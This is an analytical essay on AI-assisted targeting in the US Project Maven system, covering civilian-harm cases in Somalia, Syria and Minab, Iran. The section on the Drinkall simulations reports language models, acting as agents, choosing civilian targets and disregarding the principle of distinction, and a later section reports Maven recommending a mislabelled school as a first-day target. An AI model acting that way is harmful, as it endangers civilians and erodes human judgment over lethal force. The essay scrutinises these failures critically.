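The strongest evidence that Maven saves labour comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. One of the corps's generals told MeriTalk (2024) that it started as a test of using AI to search a wide area for potential targets and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire. Soldiers located possible targets, filtered out those they could not lawfully attack, ranked the rest and assigned them to units. The exercises progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Software engineers worked beside the soldiers and revised the system in 90-day cycles.

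Emelia Probasco's team at Georgetown's CSET interviewed participants and watched one of the development exercises in June 2023. They report that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people and is regarded by many as the most efficient in US history.

The comparison behind this impressive result is rougher than it looks. Probasco does not publish the measure of performance, because the military still uses the system. The 2003 figure seems to include supporting staff, while the figure of 20 excludes the engineers, data labellers and satellite operators who support the cell. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, against an enemy who was trying to hide. The true saving in staff could still be large even if it is well below a hundredfold.

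Later accounts have changed the finding slightly. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for the claim that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately "by a factor of 100". But Probasco compared numbers of staff, 2,000 to 20, which is a ratio of 100. A cell with a hundredth of the staff doesn't necessarily make each decision a hundred times faster.

Army leaders hoped to go further. Probasco gives their goal for the Army's firing units as "one thousand high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. Probasco does not say that the same 20 people would do all the work. If they did, they would have 72 person-seconds for each decision (20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000). Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the goal as helping "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander who personally considered each one would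 have 3.6 seconds for it.

Neither number shows how long anyone would spend on a strike. Some decisions are easy, and if the cell dismissed 900 of the 1,000 candidates in 20 person-seconds each, it would have 54,000 person-seconds left for the other 100, or nine person-minutes each. The hourly figure also leaves out any work done beforehand.

But an average can also conceal how little time one person has. Suppose the cell has only one lawyer, who must review all of those 100 targets within the hour. The lawyer can give each target only 36 seconds, however much time the other 19 people have. The same applies to a single approving officer. Anyone checking whether such a cell can exercise judgment would need to know how long the slowest necessary reviewer has for each target, and how many targets that person sends back.

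Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza led to a dispute over how people reviewed its targets. Lavender produced a database that at one point identified 37,000 potential human targets, mostly suspected junior militants, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. In that account, analysts reviewed the system's reports and passed suitable targets to a more senior intelligence officer, who could confirm a strike. Early news reports suggested that reviewers had only seconds for each name. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and say that Lavender's use instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. But if commanders accepted a list on which one name in ten was wrong, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would be there by mistake, and reviewers would have to find them. Even then, their ability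 to do so would depend heavily on how long they spent on each name and whether they had any evidence from outside the system.

### What language models added

Maven's older models recognise objects in images. The language models that Palantir added later work mostly with text and the output of other software. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Users can now question the system in ordinary English, have it analyse documents they upload, and build assistants for particular jobs.

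Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. An analyst might ask where fuel trucks have been gathering at night instead of looking through 400 separate sightings. The answer could reveal something that no single image shows. It would also be harder to check than a yellow box, because the analyst can't see at a glance whether the model left out some of the sightings.

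An official at the agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, or about one every 17 seconds. Neither account explains what counts as processing a target, so the figure could include many that people would reject at once. The reported gain is also in capacity, and US forces in Iran struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day.

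Accounts disagree about Claude's role. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and simplifies the operator's work. According to the article, which relies partly on the journalist Shashank Joshi, Claude does not directly recommend targets. Manson similarly says that language models are speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding the targets through computer vision.

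Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a larger role for Maven and Claude as a combined system. According to Klare, commanders can use it to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and to rank the targets by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Manson's description and Klare's could both be right if other models did the detection and Claude helped sort and rank the results. The disagreement with Defense One is harder to resolve, because a ranked list of targets is a recommendation in any ordinary sense. Defense One mainly argues that Maven's core functions existed before Claude, which shows that Maven can run without Claude but not what Claude did once it was added. Klare doesn't name a source for the ranking or say which part of the system performs it.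 The public evidence makes it reasonable to say that Claude helped staff handle information about targets faster, but not that it chose the targets or that it had no influence on which ones a commander saw first.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since led the government to order Claude's removal. CSIS found it unclear which other companies' models would replace it in Maven. A new model might rank the same targets differently, and staff who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn the new model's typical errors.

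### Language models choosing targets in simulations

One experiment suggests that the choice of model could matter a lot. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 act as agents in 90 simulated crises across three regions. He recorded how often they chose civilian targets and targets with both civilian and military uses. He also gave the strikes a simulated casualty value, a score for expected civilian harm modelled on military planners' estimates.

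All three models chose civilian targets, which violates the principle of distinction. Drinkall reports breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with an average casualty value of 28.4, while Gemini chose 0.90, with an average casualty value of 17.6. Across the models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test at the start of a scenario would have missed some of the worst behaviour.

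Drinkall tested ordinary public versions of three models, without the special training, restrictions or human reviewers that a military system might have, so the study does not show what Maven would do. He did not test Claude, and newer models have since overtaken all three. He presents the work as a proof of concept for testing models before armed forces use them. The gap between Llama and Gemini is the most useful result for that purpose, because it shows that a military replacing one language model with another can't assume the new one will treat civilian targets the same way. A reviewer might catch a proposal to bomb a hospital, but someone reviewing one strike at a time would find it much harder to notice that a model tends to propose strikes with slightly more civilian harm.

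### Maven in the Iran campaign

The 2026 war against Iran was by far the largest test of Maven in combat. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield". Klare cites a White House count from 8 April that included more than 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air-defence and 1,450 industrial targets. CSIS writes that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, but does not say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison.

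After those first 1,000 targets, US forces averaged roughly 410 a day over the next 11 days, by Adm. Cooper's count of 11 March. For the rest of the 38 days, the average was about 290. The campaign was fastest at the start, which suggests that its early speed came from a long list of prepared targets. This fits Albergotti's account of Central Command's decades-old target list. However, aircraft and munitions also run short as a war goes on, so the slowdown doesn't prove that Maven found few new targets.

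The first day's total is therefore poor evidence of how quickly anyone made decisions. Later strikes are probably better evidence. Manson expected many of Iran's military assets to be on the move, so US forces would have to find them during the fighting. A Central Command spokesperson told her that AI tools were helping to generate "points of interest", the same phrase the 18th Airborne Corps had used for Ukraine.

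Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has made a bolder claim. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, this makes each planner well over a thousand times more productive, which is more than ten times the saving that Probasco reported from the exercises. Sankar's company sells the software, and he gave no details of what the one person did. That person almost certainly relied on target files, imagery and labels that many others had produced. If so, his figure measures how quickly someone can assemble a plan from existing material, but not how much of that material anyone had checked.

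## Early Maven-aided strikes in Somalia and Syria

Supporters of Maven claim that it protects civilians as well as speeding up strikes. The longest record for testing that claim comes from Somalia, where the military first installed Maven's object-recognition models in December 2017. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by the journalist Namir Shabibi (2026), compares the harm to civilians in Somalia before and after the models were installed. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept published it on 18 November 2026. Shabibi takes the installation date, and most of what he reports about the software's use, from Katrina Manson's book. The counts of strikes and deaths are Airwars's own.

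The table covers the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. Its figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's article, except for deaths per strike, which is deaths divided by strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
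| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate therefore accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths, and the larger number of strikes for the other 35.

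The rise in the rate could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine. At that rate, about 22 of the 153 strikes would have harmed civilians, and Airwars recorded a little over 30. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four.

### The rule change of March 2017

Nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Under President Obama's 2013 rules, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The government never published Trump's directive, but Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that it let US forces attack anyone they were "reasonably certain" belonged to an armed group, and accept civilian deaths within the limits of the law of war.

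Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who headed US special operations in Africa until June 2017, described an even looser standard. He told Amnesty that any man of military age had become a legitimate target if he was with known members of the Islamist group al-Shabaab in an area thought to support it. Africa Command, which runs US military operations on the continent, replied that his account did not accurately reflect its standards. If Bolduc was right, the change would have increased the number of strikes and led the military to count more dead civilians as fighters.

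Strikes in Somalia were already rising quickly before Maven arrived. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* gives 14 for 2016, 47 for 2018 and 63 for 2019, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* gives 35 for 2017. (Airwars's totals are higher and include strikes that the United States has not confirmed.) There were two and a half times as many strikes in 2017, the year of the rule change, as in 2016, and Maven was not in use until 2017 was nearly over. The number then rose by about a third in each of the next two years.

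Shabibi's "before" period therefore combines about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the loose ones. The strict rules also changed in 2016, when the Obama administration began allowing air strikes to protect American and African troops, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. A fairer test of Maven would compare the last nine months of 2017 with 2018 and 2019, since the loose rules applied throughout. It would have only a few dozen strikes in the "before" period, but it would at least separate the software's effect from that of Trump's directive.

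Amnesty's cases give some idea of what those nine months were like. It investigated five incidents in one region, in which 14 civilians died. Three of them, with ten of the deaths, took place between 16 October and 6 December 2017. In one, a strike killed three farmers who had been irrigating their land late at night and were camping beside a road. Two of these incidents came before Maven and the other in the month it arrived, so US strikes were evidently killing civilians under the new rules without help from the software. (Amnesty thought a US strike the most plausible cause of the December deaths; Africa Command had no record of one that matched.)

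Shabibi acknowledges the rule change and adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military came to use private contractors more. Africa Command attributed the rise in strikes to Somali forces, which it said had become more capable and were gathering information in raids that led to new targets. Shabibi also points out that a tool for finding more targets would be expected to lead to more strikes, but the rise fits the other explanations just as well.

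### How many of the strikes used Maven

The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. Maven may have assisted only a small share of those in Somalia, since the special operators at Baledogle airbase at first disconnected the software. Manson told Hendrix that it was "extremely shonky" for years even after they began using it again. In Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026), she said special operations forces had used Maven only on a "piecemeal scale" before 2024.

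Somalia was a convenient place to try an unreliable system. Manson told Hendrix that Project Maven chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers", and partly because someone on the team knew a commander. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

Airwars's totals can't show whether Maven made strikes safer or more dangerous for civilians. Suppose Maven assisted 30 of the 153 later strikes, a number invented for illustration. If none of those 30 harmed a civilian, the 31 or so harmful strikes would all fall among the other 123, a rate of one in four, and Maven would have been a great success. If the 123 unassisted strikes were instead exactly as risky as those before December 2017, about 18 of them would have harmed civilians. That would leave about 13 harmful strikes among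 the 30 that Maven assisted, which would be a disaster. In both cases, the overall rate would be one in five.

The Intercept headlined the story *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is accurate about the order of events, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the deaths. Shabibi is more careful, writing that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from a large enough sample, and that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

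This narrower finding is sound, and it matters because people who built and sold Maven have claimed the opposite. Kraus quotes a team member who argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone feeds sooner. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Either may be right about particular cases. But the rate of harm in Somalia did not fall, as it should have if Maven had made strikes there much safer overall and nothing else had pushed the rate up. Only the Pentagon has the records that could show whether the assisted strikes were safer than the rest.

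The military may not have kept usable records of these early strikes. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for how well people did the same work. After strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a senior US official said AI had helped identify the targets. But when The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) and Airwars looked into the death of a 20-year-old student in those strikes, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been used.

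### Africa Command's count

Africa Command disputes both the number of deaths and the reasons for them. In March 2019 it maintained that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed about 800 al-Shabaab fighters and no civilians. Officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they checked allegations against surveillance footage, intercepted signals and public reports. They did not send anyone to the sites because it was dangerous and they were largely confident in the evidence they already had. They also said that al-Shabaab circulated old or doctored footage and coerced people into making false claims.

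False claims are a problem for Airwars too, since it relies partly on local media. Independent evidence is scarce because al-Shabaab bans smartphones in its territory and punishes people it suspects of spying. To address this, Airwars grades each claim by the number and credibility of its sources.

On 1 April 2018 the command announced the deaths of five "terrorists" near the town of El Buur. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, ending its record of zero civilian casualties. The Intercept later published the Pentagon's investigation, which found that the strike had followed standard operating procedures.

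In early 2020, the command's count of civilian deaths still included only those two people, while Airwars estimated that US actions had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007. Researchers from Columbia Law School and the Center for Civilians in Conflict found that the command had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya without interviewing a single civilian witness. A spokesperson said the command lacked access to al-Shabaab's strongholds and had other ways of assessing claims. The official count rose from no deaths before Maven to two after it, which is too few to compare the two periods.

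In 2025 Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, so outsiders now have less information about its strikes. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 air strikes in Somalia in 2026 as of 3 December.

### The van at Barisha

Much more is known about one strike in Syria, because NPR sued the Pentagon for its file on the strike. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat was on his way home from work at an olive press, in a van with two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. US aircraft fired on the van, killing both cousins. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand in the attack.

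Manson's book disclosed Maven's role in this more than six years later. According to Shabibi's account of the book, most US surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) gives the military's timeline. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van near an intersection where US forces had just fought armed men. It turned onto the road towards the compound, with soldiers about 344 metres ahead. They watched it drive 165 metres and did nothing to turn it back. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept moving. At 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. When the men got out and ran, US forces fired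 at them again.

### What the detection could tell the commander

The commander could learn from Maven's output that a vehicle was there, where it was and, over several frames, which way it was heading. This was useful because a vehicle that nobody had noticed was approaching soldiers at night, and it might have been carrying a bomb.

The detection could not show who was in the van, why they had taken that road or whether they knew a raid was under way. US forces had fired near the village earlier that night to keep people indoors, but Barakat said he and his friends saw no such warning. The road was also the shortest way to his home. Even a perfect vehicle detector would have given the same result for three farm workers as for three gunmen, and testers would have scored both detections as correct.

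Maven seems to have brought the van to the commander's attention, and without Maven the troops might have noticed it later or not at all. But people judged the van hostile from its direction and its failure to stop. That evidence for attacking it was weak and did not come from Maven, so Shabibi goes too far in calling the strike an "AI-powered attack".

It is unclear how early Maven detected the van. At 15 miles an hour, the van would have needed about 25 seconds to cover those 165 metres. If Maven gave the troops extra time, they did not use it to warn the driver sooner.

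Maven's supporters tell a story with the opposite outcome. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson described a farmer who walked into view just as US forces were about to strike. People took about 40 seconds to notice him, while the AI spotted him very quickly, and the forces called off the attack. *Point, click, destroy*, which calls the man a shepherd, reports that a human analyst spotted him and that Maven found him in under a second when the team later tested it on the same video. In that account, Maven did not save the man, though it could save someone in a similar situation.

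In both cases the software detected something that people had missed or were slow to see. The analyst watching the shepherd already had a target, so an extra person was a reason to wait. The troops at Barisha were expecting attackers, and they took an extra vehicle for a threat. Better detection probably protects civilians in the first situation, but in the second it can expose them to attack unless someone can also find out who they are.

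### Why the military rejected Barakat's claim

NPR (2019) reported Barakat's account within six weeks and supported it with an analysis of photographs of the van and shrapnel. The military assessed the claim in 2020 and rejected it, concluding that the men had shown hostile intent by ignoring the warning shots. Central Command called the force "appropriate, necessary and proportionately scaled".

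The rest of its case was weak. A pilot had taken secondary explosions as a sign of weapons in the van, but the reviewers could not determine what had exploded. An official withdrew an early report that someone had fired from the van. The military found no weapons, according to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). An analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were fighters, but Central Command found no record that anyone had written one.

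The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat, but they objected that photographs of the scene lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where they were taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, written by a member of Airwars's staff, points out that social media platforms routinely strip out this information. Airwars had not seen the military raise this objection in the 1,300 earlier case files it was reviewing.

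Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the review focused on whether troops had acted reasonably on the information they had, and did not properly assess whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants. Reviewers with that focus have little reason to examine how the van came to the commander's attention, or what else the troops could have learned about it before firing.

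After NPR published the file, Central Command opened a second review. In mid-2024 it said the review was nearly finished and would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi reports that the military never released the result.

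## The 2026 strike on the school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, at least one US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Some of the records used to prepare the war's first strikes were more than ten years old. The people preparing those strikes had weeks, while the troops at Barisha had less than a minute to work out who was in the van they were watching.

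The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what the public knows about the targeting comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts don't all agree.

### The morning of the strike

Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Staff at the school decided to send the children home and phoned their parents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45, but witnesses gave later times. A teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers said the first missile hit at around 11:16, according to Airwars (2026), and reports began to appear on social media shortly after 11:30. If the witnesses are right, the missile hit about an hour and a half after the war began.

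Airwars counts at least two missiles that hit the school and the pharmacy next door, while the AP could confirm only one. In the compound as a whole, several weapons struck at least five buildings. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

In April, Minab's prosecutor put the death toll at 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and gives 168 as its upper figure. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 deaths, and Iranian officials at least 175. The lower figures are more convincing because Airwars checked the names one by one and the prosecutor had no obvious reason to revise the state's total downwards.

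### A base building becomes a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, according to The New York Times (2026). The watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

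The US record still showed a military site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this entry.

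An analyst who compared an image from 2013 with one from 2017 would almost certainly have noticed the change, which journalists found within days of the strike. But for years analysts had little reason to open the file. The New York Times reports that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, rather than on Iran's navy. That was a sensible way to assign a limited number of analysts in peacetime, but it meant the naval records had been neglected when President Trump made Iran's navy a top priority of the war and planners needed them.

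### The analyst's note of 2019

In 2019 one analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. A US official gave the AP a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread sufficiently across staffs and agencies and the people developing targets did not know about it.

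The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

A careful analyst caught the error seven years before the strike, but it made no difference. Someone had to transfer the information from one system to the other by hand, and it seems nobody did. A second careful analyst who checked only the official record would have found no sign of the first analyst's work.

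People reviewed the building several more times without updating the database, according to The Decoder, which also cites The New York Times as reporting that the imagery was seven years old. If so, the age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake, because a picture from 2019 would have been taken well after the fence, the entrances and the play area appeared. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a 2018 satellite image already showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The reviewers' picture may have been too coarse to show these details, or they may have looked at it with the label already in mind, much as the crew of the Vincennes interpreted an airliner's movements after someone had tagged it "F-14".

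### The reviews before the strike

It is unclear how the building was labelled on the target list. One person told the Post that it was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot on the list in the same area, but not whether planners had confused the two. The New York Times reports that the DIA's coding labelled the building a military target when it reached Central Command, where officers used the outdated data to create the coordinates. The wording would have mattered to a reviewer, because "factory" at least suggests features to look for, such as lorries and a loading bay, while "part of a naval base" fits almost any building behind a wall.

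Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may have missed an updated check because of the campaign's speed and scale. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that analysts had been unable to update all the information in time, and one said the cause was "obviously old info."

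The shortage of time was partly a choice. If analysts had spent half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets, comparing the newest image with the oldest one on file and searching the internet for the site, the work would have taken 500 hours, or about two weeks for six people. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building their lists. Such a check might well have revealed the school at Minab, which, as Albergotti notes, Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

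Staff also had reason to look at the building when estimating civilian harm from strikes on the rest of the base, because they needed to know what stood nearby. The school and a clinic were both close, but an estimator who relied on the old record would have mistaken them for part of the base.

The officer who approved the target probably had the least chance of spotting the mistake. A three-star commander usually gives approval, or someone higher if the target is sensitive, but the Post could not establish who approved this one. A summary of the target would have shown a plausible label and exact coordinates, with nothing to suggest a playground, and the lawyers would have based their advice on the same label. The officer could still have asked how many sites on the list had not been compared with a recent image. That question requires no knowledge of Minab, and the answer might have been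 reason to hold back a whole group of targets.

The last opportunity came on the morning of the strike, when live video of the site would have shown parents arriving to collect their children. There is no public evidence that anyone was watching, and the crew of a ship that launches a Tomahawk can't see what the missile is about to hit.

### Conflicting accounts of Maven's part

Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were responsible for the error. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that they thought it was a common kind of human error. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who built the target lists, and he concluded that AI would probably not have made this mistake.

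Similar mistakes happened before the current software existed. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

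In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven Smart System then recommended it as a target for the first day. The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

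Erfan's summary adds that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. His headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", is stronger than his text, in which the investigators also cite outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

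On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said AI had helped with the targeting but he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg had not reported otherwise. His remark doesn't resolve the concern of witnesses who warned Congress on 16 September against relying on human approval alone, because a person can approve a target freely and still be unable to see what is wrong with it.

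The March and September accounts conflict less than they seem to. In March, officials mainly explained that people had entered the wrong label and others had failed to correct it. Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody noticed the error in 2026. Excessive trust in software could be part of the reason, even if the software never invented anything.

It is much less clear whether the school would have survived without Maven. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site wasn't already on a target list. In that case Maven may only have repeated an old entry, and planners using older methods might have struck the same building. But Maven may have moved the strike up to the first day, when reviewers were busiest. It may also have made a ten-year-old entry look like a new finding. The Post's account of how staff used Maven in planning does not link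 the system to the school.

The staff's belief that Maven would flag stale data is the most instructive detail, if accurate. They seem to have treated the lack of a warning as evidence that the record was sound, which is a less familiar form of automation bias than following a bad instruction. But the lack of a warning was not evidence of this if, as Palantir maintains, Maven was not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence. Even a careful analyst who misunderstood what the software did could therefore have moved on to the next target without checking the record.

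Claude's role is even harder to establish. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it does not directly create targets. Amnesty International USA complained that Anthropic's chief executive had told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. No public evidence connects Claude to the entry for the school.

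The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the site's history in Maven. If the system tags each piece of data with its source, as Manson has reported, investigators should be able to trace where the label came from and when the site was added to the list.

### The civilian-protection staff

No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut the staff who do this work by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department, only one of them at Central Command. Hegseth also reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the AP that the cuts to the office stopped its work updating the no-strike lists.

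A former Pentagon official told the AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. But part of the problem predates both. Bryant said the no-strike list was already well known to be out of date when he worked at the Pentagon. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, before the office existed, and a full staff might have missed it too.

The cuts did remove people whose job was to ask about civilians and who had a reason to look beyond the target file. The half-hour check described above would have taken each member of Central Command's former team of ten 50 hours, a little over a working week. One person would have needed about three months. However careful, the remaining specialist at Central Command would have had no realistic chance of reaching Minab on the list unless someone had already picked it out as a risk.

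### The duty to verify a target

The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions states these duties most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. Planners who have had a building on file for years must therefore do a lot to meet these duties.

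A school can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools. When the Post asked about this, his office only pointed to his remarks. There is no public evidence that anyone used this school in that way. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers, which makes no legal difference.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", so the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the base next door, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). It also found that the school was "clearly identifiable". Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) quotes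 the mission as saying that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence".

Accounts differ on which war crime the mission meant. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News report, describes it as launching indiscriminate attacks, and Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, quotes similar wording from the mission's report. But EconoTimes quotes the offence of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". In law, indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective. The missile hit the building it was aimed at, but the mission could argue that a building nobody had properly verified was not such an objective.

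The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The mission had no access to American records because the US government did not answer its requests for information and meetings. Without those records, the mission could establish what the building looked like, but not what any particular officer knew about it.

The main legal defence is that the strike was an honest mistake. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and an officer had some reason to believe the DIA when it labelled the target as military. War crimes generally require intent or, on some views, recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Central Command relied on the lack of intent in 2016, when it concluded that the US bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, had not been a war crime. Trump has likewise said of Minab that "nobody did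 that on purpose."

This defence is much stronger for individuals than for the military as a whole. "Reasonably available" information includes anything a reasonable check would have found, and Amnesty International USA argues that the Pentagon should have collected and verified it. The analyst's note makes the failure worse, because someone in the US intelligence system already knew. But a criminal court would have to ask what the approving officer knew, and there is no sign that the officer had seen the note. The United States may have breached its duty to verify the target, and may owe the families compensation, even if no individual committed a crime.

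A case for recklessness would need evidence that a senior officer knew many of the records were years out of date and ordered the strikes anyway. Remarks by CNN's sources and Bryant suggest that the problem was known, but they don't show who knew about it when the list was submitted for approval.

### The unpublished investigation

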